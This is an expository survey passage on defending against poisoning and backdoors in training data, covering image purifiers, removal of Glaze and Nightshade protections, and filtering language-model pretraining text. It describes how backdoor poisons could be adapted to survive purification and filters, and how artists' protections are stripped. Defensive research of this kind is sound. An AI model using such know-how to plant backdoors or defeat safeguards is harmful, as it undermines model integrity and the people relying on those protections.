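The attack was most effective with a perturbation bound of 8, but even then the backdoor worked on only 8.4% of triggered images. Smaller perturbations made the attack itself too weak.

This is a mild test, because the attacker weakens his perturbation and gains only a lower chance of being noticed. He could instead keep the bound at 16 and add a term to his objective that keeps the features f(x + δ) close to f(x). The feature extractor in the experiments is a standard network, so he could run it himself. He could also purify his images while making them and adjust the perturbations until they survive purification. Geiping and colleagues did something similar when they accounted for random cropping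 while making their poisons, and this restored most of the lost success. The published test doesn't rule out either approach, though neither is certain to work against Mendata, and the attacker doesn't know the curator's reference data.

Most attacks start from randomly chosen clean images. *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* argues that some images are much easier to turn into poison than others, and uses an image generator to create suitable ones.

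In a more demanding test, Liu and colleagues let the attacker prepare for their noise by adding random noise of the same kind while making his backdoor poisons. The success rate against the defended model rose from 21.5% to 31.1%, or to 30.5% when he also imitated the friendly noise. The reported uncertainties are 8 to 9 percentage points, so the increase may be due to chance, but the test doesn't show that preparing for the noise is useless. As the researchers argue, the attacker can't prepare for every possible noise pattern, since an image with p pixel values has 2ᵖ patterns if the noise raises or lowers each value by a fixed amount. But he may need only a sample of them, as Geiping and colleagues did with random crops, which also come in a great many combinations.

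### Rebuilding images with a generative model

A generative model learns to produce images like those it trained on, so a curator can use it as a more general standard than a set of reference images. Starting from a suspect image, the model generates a similar one and replaces some of the fine detail, ideally including the poison.

Bhat, Jiang and colleagues, in *PureGen*, tried two kinds of generative model. The first is an energy-based model, a network G that gives every image a number called its energy. Images that resemble the training data have low energy, and the poisoned images in their tests had noticeably higher energy than clean ones. To purify an image x, they repeat the update

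x → x − s × ∇G(x) + √(2s) × z

where s is a small step size and z is fresh random noise. The gradient term moves the image towards lower energy, and the noise disturbs any carefully arranged pattern. After about 150 steps, a poisoned image was closer to the clean original than to its poisoned version. With many more steps, it moved away from the original again.

The second is a diffusion model, a network trained to reverse noise that software adds to images in many small steps. To purify an image, the curator adds noise for a limited number of steps and lets the network remove it. The noise has to be strong enough to hide the poison but weak enough that the network still recovers the same frog. Diffusion models usually train on 1,000 noise steps. Bhat and colleagues found that a model trained on only the first 250 couldn't generate realistic pictures from pure noise but was better at purification.

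They tested this model on Narcissus, a clean-label backdoor that requires little knowledge of the training data, with a perturbation bound of 16/255. With 75 purification steps, the backdoor's average success rate was 7.1% and the trained classifier's accuracy was 91.0%. With 150 steps, the success rate fell to 4.2% and accuracy fell to 89.6%. They measured 0.82 seconds for 150 steps of the energy-based model and 2.22 seconds for 75 steps of the diffusion model, so each diffusion step took about five times as long.

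Some of the same researchers later tried to replace the many steps with one. Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues (2025), in *PUREVQ-GAN*, use a network that divides an image of 32 × 32 pixels into a grid of 8 × 8 positions and describes each position by a list of 256 numbers. It then replaces each list with the closest of 512 lists in a fixed codebook, and a second network rebuilds the image from these. Each position can take only 512 values, or 9 bits, so the network has to describe the whole image in

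8 × 8 × 9 = 576 bits

The original image takes 24,576. The short description is meant to have room for the frog but not for the poison. A third network, the discriminator, learns to tell rebuilt images from real ones, and training against it keeps the rebuilt images sharp. Without it, the poison still disappeared, but the images were blurry and the classifier became less accurate.

Branch and colleagues used CIFAR-10 to compare their method with earlier ones and with JPEG compression, the ordinary way to shrink image files, which discards fine detail. Each cell gives the attack's success rate and then the accuracy.

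| Treatment | Gradient matching | Narcissus | Bullseye Polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44%, 94.8% | 44.0%, 94.9% | 46%, 89.8% |
| EPIC | 10%, 85.1% | 27.3%, 82.2% | 42%, 82.0% |
| Friendly noise | 0%, 91.2% | 8.3%, 91.0% | 8%, 87.8% |
| JPEG | 0%, 90.0% | 1.8%, 92.9% | 0%, 90.4% |
| PureGen, energy-based | 1%, 93.0% | 1.4%, 92.9% | 0%, 87.5% |
| PureGen, diffusion | 0%, 90.9% | 1.6%, 91.0% | 0%, 91.5% |
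| PureVQ-GAN | 0%, 92.8% | 1.6%, 94.6% | 0%, 91.4% |

JPEG compression stopped all three attacks almost as completely as the generative models, although it requires no training and no clean data. The generative models' advantage was in accuracy, with PureVQ-GAN scoring 1 to 3 percentage points higher than JPEG. Bhat and colleagues had also found that JPEG often beat the best earlier defences. However, JPEG is public and predictable, so an attacker can easily prepare for it.

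Without a defence, gradient matching succeeded in only 44% of trials, compared with 85% in the CIFAR-10 experiments with Mendata. The 44% is close to the 45% that Geiping and colleagues reported for a bound of 8/255, so this poison was probably weaker than the one used to test Mendata, and we can't tell from the table whether generative models are better than Mendata. The evidence for PureGen is broader in one respect, because Bhat and colleagues ran 100 trials of gradient matching. If an attack fails in all 100, its true success rate is probably below 3%.

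The results for PureVQ-GAN need independent confirmation. Branch and colleagues say it is more than 50 times as fast as methods that take many steps, but they give no timings. The speedup applies to purifying the images, not to training the purifier. The main version of the purifier has 300 million parameters, while the ResNet-18 it protects has about 11 million. They also report that the rebuilt images differ from the originals by an average of about 2.5 or less on a scale from 0 to 255, which is a surprisingly small error for images that are each rebuilt from a 576-bit description. Their reference list gives unrelated papers for EPIC and friendly noise.

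Branch and colleagues describe using PureVQ-GAN on test images as well as training data, purifying each test image before the finished model classifies it. That could remove a backdoor's trigger from the input, so a low attack success rate would not necessarily mean that the model has no backdoor. PureGen changes only the training data.

### Purifying with a small clean set

*ECLIPSE* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) argues that earlier diffusion purifiers needed too much clean data. One assumed that the defender had the entire clean training set, but a defender who had that could simply train on it. For CIFAR-10, ECLIPSE trains its diffusion model on about 2,000 clean images, equal in number to 4% of the training set. For ImageNet, the figure is 1.5%. Enlarging this set by copying the images several times worked better than using the usual crops and rotations, which alter the distribution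 that the diffusion model is meant to learn.

The purifier adds noise to each image over 100 steps, then removes it. Next, it converts the image to greyscale with a probability of 40% and adds a little more noise. The greyscale step counters poison that changes colours over large areas, which ordinary noise is slow to remove.

Wang and colleagues prove that adding noise never makes a poisoned dataset easier to distinguish from a clean one. If pₜ and qₜ are the distributions of the poisoned and clean images after noise for a time t, then

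∂D(pₜ ‖ qₜ)/∂t ≤ 0

where D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose the poison raises one pixel value by 8 and the noise has a standard deviation of 8. The divergence for that value is 8²/(2 × 8²), or 0.5. With a standard deviation of 32, it is only 0.03.

However, the theorem doesn't give the amount of noise needed. With independent noise, the divergences of the pixel values add up. If the poison shifts all 3,072 values in a picture by 8, noise of size 32 still leaves a total divergence of 96, and someone who knew the exact pattern could recognise it with near certainty. Enough noise to hide the pattern completely would hide the frog too. The method therefore relies on the diffusion model to leave the pattern out when it restores the image.

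ECLIPSE is meant for poison that lowers a model's overall accuracy, so the researchers measured accuracy and not whether a hidden property survived. Across nine attacks on CIFAR-10, it raised the average accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 27% to 84%, compared with 79% for JPEG compression. On clean data, it lowered accuracy from 95% to 90%, and JPEG lowered it to 85%. The loss on clean data matters because a curator who doesn't know whether the data are poisoned would have to purify them either way.

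Across eight of the attacks, diffusion alone gave an average accuracy of only 60%, compared with 84% when the researchers included the greyscale and noise steps. They designed one of the nine attacks to defeat ECLIPSE. They turned the network inside the diffusion model into a classifier with a similar structure and optimised the poison against it. Accuracy after purification was still 83%. But this attack didn't simulate the removal of noise, so a better-prepared attacker might do more damage.

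ECLIPSE lost most of its advantage on ImageNet's larger images. Wang and colleagues found that JPEG compression did slightly better than ECLIPSE against two of three attacks with both networks they tested, though it again reduced accuracy on clean data more. The evidence that generative purifiers outperform simple compression therefore comes mainly from small images.

In *DataElixir*, Zhou, Lv and colleagues (2024) purify images with a diffusion model and check whether the predicted label changes along the way. A change suggests that a trigger had determined the label. They then train a clean model to assign new labels, and report success against nine backdoor attacks. Relabelling could help with mislabelled poison like that in *BadNets*, where removing only the yellow square would leave a stop sign with the wrong label.

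### Who vouches for the purifier's own training data?

A generative model can only restore data to the patterns it learned as normal, so if its own training data is poisoned, it might learn to preserve a trigger. The methods address this risk in different ways.

| Method | What it learns from | Work for each image |
|---|---|---|
| Mendata | Reference data, plus a feature extractor trained on ImageNet | At most 30 rounds, with 5% or 10% of the images changed in each |
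| PureGen | Public images, which may differ from the data to be purified | About 150 energy-based steps or 75 diffusion steps |
| ECLIPSE | Clean images equal to 1.5–4% of the training set | 100 steps of noise and their removal |
| PureVQ-GAN | The poisoned dataset itself | One pass through the network |

Branch and colleagues argue that their purifier can safely learn from the poisoned dataset because 99% of it is clean. The purifier removed the poison in their tests, but that poison was designed to mislead a classifier. An attacker who knew about the purifier could try to make the poison's pattern easy for it to learn, for example by adding the same faint trigger to every poisoned image. The argument also fails if most of the images are poisoned, as in the attacks that ECLIPSE addresses.

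Bhat and colleagues report that PureGen remains effective when the generator's training data contain poison or come from a very different collection. If so, a curator could use a public generator without checking every image it was trained on, even though public image collections can contain manipulated pictures. She would still have to trust whoever trained it, because a dishonest supplier could build a generator that leaves one specific trigger in place.

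Mendata has the same difficulty with its feature extractor. Gu and colleagues showed that a hidden property can carry over when someone reuses part of a poisoned network. If the extractor gave poisoned images ordinary features, Mendata would have no basis for changing them. ECLIPSE offers the clearest solution, since it uses about 2,000 images, few enough for people to take the photographs themselves. But these have to resemble the images that need purifying, which is harder when a dataset covers thousands of subjects.

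Clean training data also can't help against poison that looks natural, such as the hats that Khaddaj and colleagues added to pictures of cats, because a good generative model would restore the hat too. Large changes to the pixels are also a problem. Wang and colleagues found that ECLIPSE was less effective against poison that blurs or distorts the whole image without a limit on the size of the change. They attribute this weakness to diffusion purification in general.

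## Does purification also erase an owner's mark, and may it?

A purifier changes an image in the same way whatever the reason someone manipulated it. An owner's mark consists of fine detail and shifts an image's features, so both Mendata and generative purifiers can damage it. Huang and colleagues intended this, because they wanted a method that works even if the curator doesn't know how a contributor manipulated the data or which hidden property she wanted. They tested Mendata both as a defence against poisoning and as what they call an attack on data tracing.

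### Mendata against radioactive data

For the tracing test, they used radioactive data, which marks each class with its own secret direction. It works less well with few classes, so they chose CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes with 500 training images each. In each of 20 trials, they drew new secret directions and marked 50 images per class, or 10% of the dataset. A p-value below 0.05 counted as detection. Without purification, the owner detected the mark in all 20 trials, and average accuracy was 70.98%.

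The researchers then purified the data using 15 kinds of reference set, which differed in size and number of marked images. The table shows the results for four of these sets. They again adjusted random noise and friendly noise to match Mendata's accuracy.

| Unmarked images in the reference | Marked images in the reference | Accuracy with Mendata | Detections after Mendata | After random noise | After friendly noise |
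|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,500 | 0 | 67.63% | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| 4,500 | 391 | 67.52% | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| 13,500 | 0 | 69.18% | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| 13,500 | 1,173 | 68.87% | 10 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

With a clean reference, the owner still detected the use of her data in 4 of 20 trials. Chance alone would produce one detection on average, and four or more only 1.6% of the time, so at least some of the models probably still carried a trace. The other 16 models may have carried one too, since a p-value of 0.06 counts as a failure just like one of 0.6, and an owner with more marked images might have detected it.

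But 0.05 is also a lenient threshold for an accusation. With a stricter one, the owner would have had at most those four detections, possibly none.

The last row shows the effect of a poor reference set, with a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.3. The set contained 1,173 of the 5,000 marked images, and those 1,173 went into the final training set unaltered. Those images probably don't explain all ten detections, because models trained on the reference set alone gave only one detection in 20 trials. But those models were also much weaker, with an accuracy of 51%.

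The difference between 4 and 10 detections in 20 trials could be chance, since a gap at least that large would occur about one time in ten if the two methods were equally good. But Mendata led to fewer detections than either kind of noise with each of the 15 reference sets. This pattern favours Mendata, although the 15 results aren't independent, because the researchers used the same 20 marked datasets throughout.

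Purification reduced accuracy more here than in the poisoning experiments. With 4,500 clean reference images, accuracy fell by more than three percentage points, compared with about half a point on CIFAR-10. With 13,500, it fell by 1.8 points. A trainer who only wants the best model would have to weigh that loss against the risk of poison or of an accusation.

A curator can weaken the marks even if she has no images known to be clean. When the nearest-neighbour detector selected 5,000 reference images, the owner detected her marks in 2 of 20 trials, and accuracy was 65.5%. With 25,000 reference images, the owner detected them in 6 trials, and accuracy was 68.8%. When random noise was used instead, the owner detected them in 5 and 13 trials, respectively. In tests by Huang and colleagues, Mendata removed fainter marks slightly less well, but these are also harder for the owner to detect.

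### Glaze and Nightshade

Some owners would rather prevent training than prove it afterwards. According to Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist*, the computer scientist Ben Zhao offered a group of artists a way to track how much of their art a model had trained on, so that they could claim a share of the profit. The painter Karla Ortiz preferred a tool that would make the model produce pictures of bananas whenever someone typed her name.

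Zhao's group at the University of Chicago released Glaze in March 2023. It protects against people who fine-tune an image generator on one artist's pictures to imitate her style. For a picture x, the software first makes a copy Ω(x, T) in a very different style T. It then looks for the change δ that minimises

‖E(x + δ) − E(Ω(x, T))‖

while keeping the visible difference below a limit. E is the part of an image generator that turns a picture into a list of numbers. The method resembles feature collision, except that the target is the same picture in another style. The Glaze team gives the example of a realistic charcoal portrait that looks unchanged to people but resembles an abstract painting to the model. A generator fine-tuned on such pictures learns the wrong style.

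Nightshade goes further and corrupts what the generator learns about a subject. The altered picture still matches its caption, but the model extracts the features of something else from it, and so learns to connect the caption with the wrong thing. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) argue that this is feasible even though generators train on billions of images, because far fewer of those images belong to any one subject. Nightshade is clean-label data poisoning that people carry out on their own work. Its purpose is to make it costly for companies to train on artists' pictures after the artists have refused. Shawn Shan, one of its developers, told The Markup's *Meet Nightshade* (2023) that it should give companies a reason to work with artists.

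### Removing the protection

Researchers soon found ways to remove these perturbations. One early method, IMPRESS, relies on the observation that protected pictures change more than ordinary ones when an image generator encodes and decodes them. It adds a second perturbation that reduces this difference. *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports that IMPRESS worked poorly for living artists and for smooth painting styles, and that it blurred even unprotected pictures. The paper also objects to IMPRESS's measure of success, because a program that sorts pictures by genre will usually still classify a very bad cubist painting as cubism, even though nobody would call it a successful imitation.

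Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) therefore used human judges in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. They protected pictures by five historical and five contemporary artists with Glaze or one of two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. They then tried four ways of getting around the protection, most of them built from ordinary image-processing software, and fine-tuned a generator on 18 pictures per artist. Judges compared the results with imitations from a generator trained on unprotected pictures. The researchers concluded that all three tools are easy to bypass. Even when they made no attempt to remove the protection, Glaze worked much less well if they fine-tuned the generator with a common program instead of the one Glaze's developers had used for testing.

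The judges were paid online workers, whom Shan and colleagues consider too inexpert to recognise a good imitation. Hönig and colleagues had asked artists to take part, but most were reluctant to help expose weaknesses in tools that protect them. Hönig's team adds that the opinion of non-artists also matters, because they may buy the imitations. This is a reasonable answer if the harm is lost sales, but less so if the artist mainly cares about her reputation among other artists.

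The most successful method, noisy upscaling, adds noise to a picture and has a generative model fill it in again. The Glaze team confirmed that it had a significant effect on the first version of their software, but replied that it also destroys part of the original, especially in faces and textured paintings, so anyone who removes the protection also loses some of the style they want to copy. Version 2.1 of Glaze includes changes to resist the method. A few months later, *GLEAN* (2024) reported promising results from a removal network trained on pictures protected by version 2.1.

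Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, took advantage of the fact that anyone can use the protection tools. They ran the tools on ordinary pictures to produce as many protected examples as they needed, and trained a network to recognise the perturbations. For a protected picture x, the network estimates the perturbation δ̂, and the software subtracts it:

cleaned picture = x − δ̂

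LightShed recognised 99.98% of the Nightshade pictures in its test and flagged none of the unprotected ones. These figures measure detection, not how well a generator learns from the cleaned pictures. The researchers report that removal was also effective, and they tested LightShed on Glaze as well.

The researchers say they published the method to warn artists and encourage better tools, and they share the code only for research. According to the LightShed project's website, people had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade more than 8.8 million times. The warning was probably useful to many of these users, but it also showed developers of image generators that such a method works.

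LightShed has to learn the typical perturbations of each protection tool, but a curator may be able to remove the protection without that step. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) found that general image-editing models can remove it, and predicted that the problem will get worse as these models improve.

### The owner has to move first

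*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) explains why better tools may not solve the problem. It studies Fawkes and LowKey, programs that alter people's photographs so that a facial recognition system trained on the altered versions fails to recognise those people in other photographs. Users alter their pictures "once and for all" before publishing them, but a company can keep copies and choose its training method years later.

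The researchers tested this on photographs of 530 celebrities. Fawkes came out in July 2020, and a recognition model published in March 2021 made it ineffective. The model's developers didn't need to know about Fawkes. A company that doesn't want to wait for such a model can run the public tool on other faces and train its own model to recognise people with or without the perturbation. If a later version of the tool is harder to defeat, the company can ignore pictures perturbed with that version and use older ones, because faces change slowly.

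Owners have the same disadvantage. The Glaze team answers that artists can update their software and protect their pictures again, but this doesn't change the copies people have already downloaded. *Glaze* (2023) also acknowledges that people can imitate an artist from works she published before the tool existed. The team describes Glaze as "not a permanent solution" and hopes it will help artists until the law does.

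Imperfect protection may still be worth having. The Glaze team compares it with spam filters and antivirus software, which are useful even though attackers sometimes get past them. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues worry that people who trust such a tool will publish photographs they would otherwise have kept private. This danger is smaller for illustrators, who have to show their work to find customers.

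The curator gains less from waiting when the owner only wants to trace her data. A style-protection tool fails as soon as one person gets around it, but an owner can gather evidence from any model trained with her mark intact. A purifier invented next year won't erase her mark from a model trained this year, and unlearning methods have had limited success in removing such traces. A trainer who waits also risks competitors releasing their models first.

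A secret mark has another advantage over Glaze. LightShed can learn what Glaze's perturbations have in common, but each owner of radioactive data draws her own random directions. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggest that such secret randomness might stop a company from learning to resist one user's perturbations by studying another's. They add that the randomness wouldn't help against a company that waits for better models. It also doesn't help much against Mendata, which can weaken marks even when their directions are unknown.

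### Marks that are harder to remove

Du and colleagues tested several tracing methods under two ordinary and three hostile conditions. Marks based on backdoors with a chosen target label remained detectable in every case. They even survived differentially private training with enough noise to make the model much worse. But they may not survive every purifier, since Mendata removed most of the effect of a clean-label backdoor.

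A backdoor is also a questionable way to protect data, because it changes how the model behaves and anyone who learns the trigger can use it. A curator has good reason to remove it, whatever the owner's intentions. Radioactive data is much less harmful, since it leaves the model's answers almost unchanged, but purification weakened it considerably.

Chen and Pattabiraman's MembershipTracker marks pictures with both noise and an unusual visual feature. Purification might remove the noise and leave the feature, but the feature alone may not be enough for the tool to work.

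### Security and evidence

A curator has a good reason to purify everything, because a mark and a poison can both be faint changes to a correctly labelled picture, and often only the contributor knows which one a change is. With Nightshade, knowing the contributor's purpose wouldn't be enough to classify the change, because the picture protects an artist by damaging the model. A company that trains a system to recognise road signs can't leave suspicious changes in its data on the assumption that most contributors mean well.

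The owner can object that her mark did no harm, so removing it made nobody safer. The mark may also have been her only way to show that a company used her work.

How serious this loss is depends mainly on whether the curator was allowed to use the data. An owner who has licensed her pictures to a company doesn't need to prove that the company trained on them, although she may want to know if it passed them on. If the company took the pictures without permission, purification removes both any poison and the evidence against the company, and an outsider can't tell which the company wanted to remove.

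Huang and colleagues justify publishing Mendata as a way to test how robust tracing methods are. That is a fair reason for research, since an owner who relies on a fragile mark should know it is fragile. But it doesn't settle whether a company may use the method on other people's pictures.

A curator could protect her model without destroying the evidence by keeping the original files and a record of where each came from, so that an owner or a court could check them later. She could also discard any protected picture she recognises instead of cleaning it. A detector as accurate as LightShed would make this easy for Nightshade pictures, and Shan and colleagues note that Nightshade would then still serve as a signal not to train on the picture. Discarding protected pictures would satisfy an artist who doesn't want anyone to train on her work, and the curator would lose only pictures she had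 no permission to use.

### What the law covers

Two provisions of US copyright law might apply to removal. One of them, Section 1201, prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to a copyrighted work. In their reply to IMPRESS, Shan and colleagues suggest that Glaze is probably such a measure and also an explicit refusal of AI training, but present the question as open. Glaze may not qualify because anyone can still view and copy a protected picture. A tracing mark fits the provision even less well, since it doesn't hinder any use of the picture.

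Section 1202 protects copyright management information, such as a work's title, its author's name and the terms of use. It forbids people to intentionally remove this information without permission if they know, or have reason to know, that doing so will aid or conceal copyright infringement. Article 7 of the EU's 2001 copyright directive contains a similar rule.

An owner could argue that her mark is a coded form of her name. The curator could reply that nobody else can read a secret mark, and that she purified every picture without knowing which ones were marked. The curator could also say that there was no infringement to conceal if the law allowed her to train on the pictures. That argument depends on separate disputes about copying works for AI training, such as the Kneschke case in Germany. The curator's reasons for purifying could also matter. A curator who can show that she was worried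 about poison is in a better position than one who described the purifier in emails as a way to avoid lawsuits.

Copyright also doesn't protect an artist's style, only particular works, as the LightShed project's website notes in discussing pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli. An artist may therefore have a claim because somebody copied her pictures to train a model, but not because the model's new pictures look like hers.

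Disclosure rules could make marks less necessary. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on, and California's AB 2013, passed in 2024, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their datasets. But a summary may name a large collection of web pages without listing individual works, so a photographer might not learn from it whether the developer used her picture. If the developer published a full list of web addresses, as LAION did for its dataset, she could search it for her website, and purification wouldn't affect what she found.

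## Can the text that trains language models be purified?

Image purifiers make many small changes that a viewer barely notices. Text has no equivalent, because the smallest possible edit to a sentence adds, deletes or replaces a whole token. Deleting the single token "not" from "the drug is not safe" reverses the meaning.

Curators of pretraining text also can't look for mismatched labels, as the nearest-neighbour filter does for images, because the labels come from the document itself and always match it, however false or harmful the document is. Fine-tuning data is easier to check because each question comes with an answer, and a reader can judge whether the answer fits.

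The amount of text rules out slow methods. At one second per document, a program would take more than six years to process 200 million documents, or a little over two days on 1,000 machines. The methods that need the least computation don't analyze the meaning of the text.

### Source records and hashes

A curator can record where every file came from and who has changed it since. In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency, CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom recommend keeping these records in a signed database that lets people add entries but not alter old ones. If somebody later finds poison in one document, the curator can look up what else came from the same source.

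She can also publish a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents. Changing a single letter gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. People who download the file later recalculate its hash and discard the file if the hashes don't match. This stops an attacker who buys an expired domain and serves new content from it. The check takes very little computation, but it also rejects pages whose owners have only corrected a typo.

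A matching hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since the curator calculated the hash. If the snapshot already contained a poisoned Wikipedia edit at that point, it will still pass every later check. For such cases, the NSA and its partners advise collectors to copy articles in random order, or to freeze edits until reviewers have looked at them. They see no such remedy for a crawl of the open web, which has no trusted original to hash.

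The source of a text can help a developer decide how far to trust it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* suggests filtering visitors' comments separately from the rest of a page and giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in. A curator could also compare copies of a page from different crawls to spot newly added comments. The study doesn't measure how well these proposals work. Removing all comments would stop the attack it describes, but would probably also remove a lot of useful discussion.

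### Copies and near copies

Removing duplicates should limit an attacker who posts the same text thousands of times. Exact copies have the same hash. For near copies, curators often use a method called MinHash. The program divides each document into overlapping sequences of, say, five words, and defines the similarity of documents A and B as

J(A, B) = (number of different sequences in both) / (number of different sequences in at least one)

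If two documents have 100 sequences each and share 80 of them, they contain 120 different sequences between them, and their similarity is 80/120, or 0.67. Comparing every pair of documents in a large corpus this way would take too long. Instead, the program gives every sequence a random number and keeps only the smallest number in each document. The smallest of all 120 numbers is equally likely to belong to any sequence, and the two documents have the same minimum only if it belongs to one of the 80 they share, so the chance of a match is 80/120. If the program repeats this with 100 sets of random numbers, about 67 of the minimums would match, so it can estimate the similarity from 100 numbers per document.

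Removing duplicates made no difference in the simulated attack through website comments. The filter compared whole documents, so two different articles with the same comment probably weren't similar enough to count as duplicates. An attacker can also generate new text each time. For *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain, the service that feeds faulty text and code to crawlers, and 98% were unique.

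### Quality filters

Most curators also discard low-quality text. Simple rules remove documents that are too short or too repetitive, for example, and a trained classifier scores the rest. In the comment study, 28.8% of the pages passed the rules, 40.4% of those passed a language filter, and 47.1% of the pages still left passed the quality classifier. As a result, 5.5% of the pages survived all three filters with planted text in them.

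The filters protect less than this suggests, because they discarded ordinary pages at nearly the same rate as poisoned ones. With the original comments left in place, 7.2% of pages survived. An attacker would have to post more comments to make up for the losses, but the poison would still make up nearly as large a share of the finished dataset as it would without filtering.

Quality filters work best against gibberish, such as the texts that Bouaziz and colleagues used to plant a secret response. Faulty code that looks normal is much harder to filter out. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues examined 322 of Poison Fountain's outputs by hand and found a false statement, a logic error or a misused or invented function in 68% of them. They then ran the service's code through a public pipeline that prepares training data for StarCoder2, a language model for programming. The pipeline accepted 93.6% of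 it, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. The pipeline checks whether a file has the form of normal code, but not whether the program does what it should.

The 93.6% applies to code that has already reached a public repository, because StarCoder2's data come from there. For web data, the researchers found 564 different documents in Common Crawl from three addresses running Poison Fountain or similar tools. In FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset, they found one page from Nepenthes, a program that traps crawlers in endless computer-generated pages. So some of this material gets into pretraining data, but one page is little evidence of the total amount and no evidence of its effect on a model.

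They also ran three published poisoning attacks through the filters. The poisoned examples survived at rates within 6.4 percentage points of their clean originals.

### Language models as judges

A language model can judge both what a document says and how it looks. As a rule of thumb, reading a token takes two arithmetic operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. Having a model with a tenth of the trained model's parameters read the whole corpus once would therefore add roughly 3% (0.1 × 2/6) to the training computation.

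The measured results are less encouraging than the price. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues gave six language models the same instructions as their three human annotators and compared the answers using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The models scored between 0.16 and 0.57 against the human labels, while the humans scored 0.92 among themselves on a related measure. If each model had flagged 68% of the documents, as the humans did, it would have agreed with them by chance on about 56% of documents (0.68² + 0.32²), and the models' scores would correspond to agreement on 63% to 81%. Stronger models may find more of the errors.

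*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested filters on a much smaller dataset of 5,040 harmless mathematics examples mixed with 100 poisoned examples. It compared three anomaly detectors, which look for text unlike the rest, with a language model that rated each example's quality. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples, which were well written and on the right subject, so a check for bad writing would not catch them.

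### A few hundred documents among millions

Suppose a corpus contains 200 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned, the number that was enough in the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues. A filter catches 99% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean ones. It removes

250 × 0.99 ≈ 248 poisoned documents, and

199,999,750 × 0.001 ≈ 200,000 clean documents.

About two poisoned documents remain, and only one in 800 of the flagged documents was poisoned.

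This would be an excellent result for the model. The training data would lose 0.1% of its text, and the attack by Souly and colleagues failed even with 100 documents. The loss would be more serious if the wrongly flagged documents came mostly from one small language or dialect. An attacker who knew about the filter could plant 25,000 documents so that 250 remained, but would have to find places to put them.

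The filter is much less useful for detecting an attack. Reading 200,000 flagged documents at one minute each would take about 3,300 hours, or roughly two years of one person's work. A corpus without poison would produce almost exactly as many flags. Half of the flagged documents would be poisoned only if the filter wrongly flagged about one clean document in 800,000.

Assuming a detection rate of 99% is also generous, given how many natural-looking examples got past the filters in the tests above. And a curator can measure that rate only on kinds of poison she already knows about.

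### Removing a whole subject

Filtering pretraining data changes what a model learns, and the best evidence comes from removing entire subjects. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning biology that might help someone build a weapon. A program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a blocklist. In one version, a small classifier then read the flagged documents and returned the harmless ones to the dataset. Because it read only those documents, the classifier used just 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

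From the main pretraining data, the researchers removed every document the blocklist flagged (8.42% of the total), then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. On one version of a test of this knowledge, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no decline in performance on unrelated subjects. The models also resisted learning the missing material during 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, but they could still use such information when a prompt included it.

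In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge from models by filtering individual tokens out of the training data. This did less harm to the models' other abilities than filtering out whole documents. They estimate that their largest filtered models learned medicine as if they had been trained with 7,000 times less computation. Filtering out parts of documents might also work for poisoned comments, since it could remove a comment and keep the article above it.

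Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, asked whether models behave worse because their training data contains so much about badly behaved AI. For some models, they filtered out most discussion of AI, flagging 9.30% of the pretraining data. For others, they kept that discussion and added invented documents, about 1% of the data, in which AI systems behaved well or badly. They then tested each model on thousands of situations with a choice between a good and a bad action.

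| Training data | Bad choices, situations covered by the invented documents | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped more than removing bad ones. The difference also lasted through the training that turns a model into a chatbot. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with added good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model.

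These experiments concern subjects that a blocklist can recognise, whereas someone planting poison tries to conceal it. A subject is also spread over many documents, so a filter that misses some still removes most of the knowledge, but a few hundred missed documents can be enough to create a backdoor. Adding good examples may not help against a backdoor either, since they are unlikely to contain the trigger.

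### Rewriting the text

The closest equivalent to image purification is to have a language model rewrite every document in its own words before training. This should destroy rare trigger strings, random tokens and owners' marks that depend on exact wording, such as a randomly chosen variable name. Rewriting takes more computation than judging because the model has to write as well as read. By the same rule of thumb, a rewriter with a tenth of the trained model's parameters would add about 7% to the computation, and probably more in practice, because writing one token at a time uses processors less efficiently.

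*Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes this kind of rewriting for fine-tuning data. The rewriter also receives some harmless examples, which play much the same role as Mendata's reference data. The paper proves that a rewriter with such examples is more likely to produce harmless training text than one without them. This proof doesn't guarantee that either rewriter removes all the poison.

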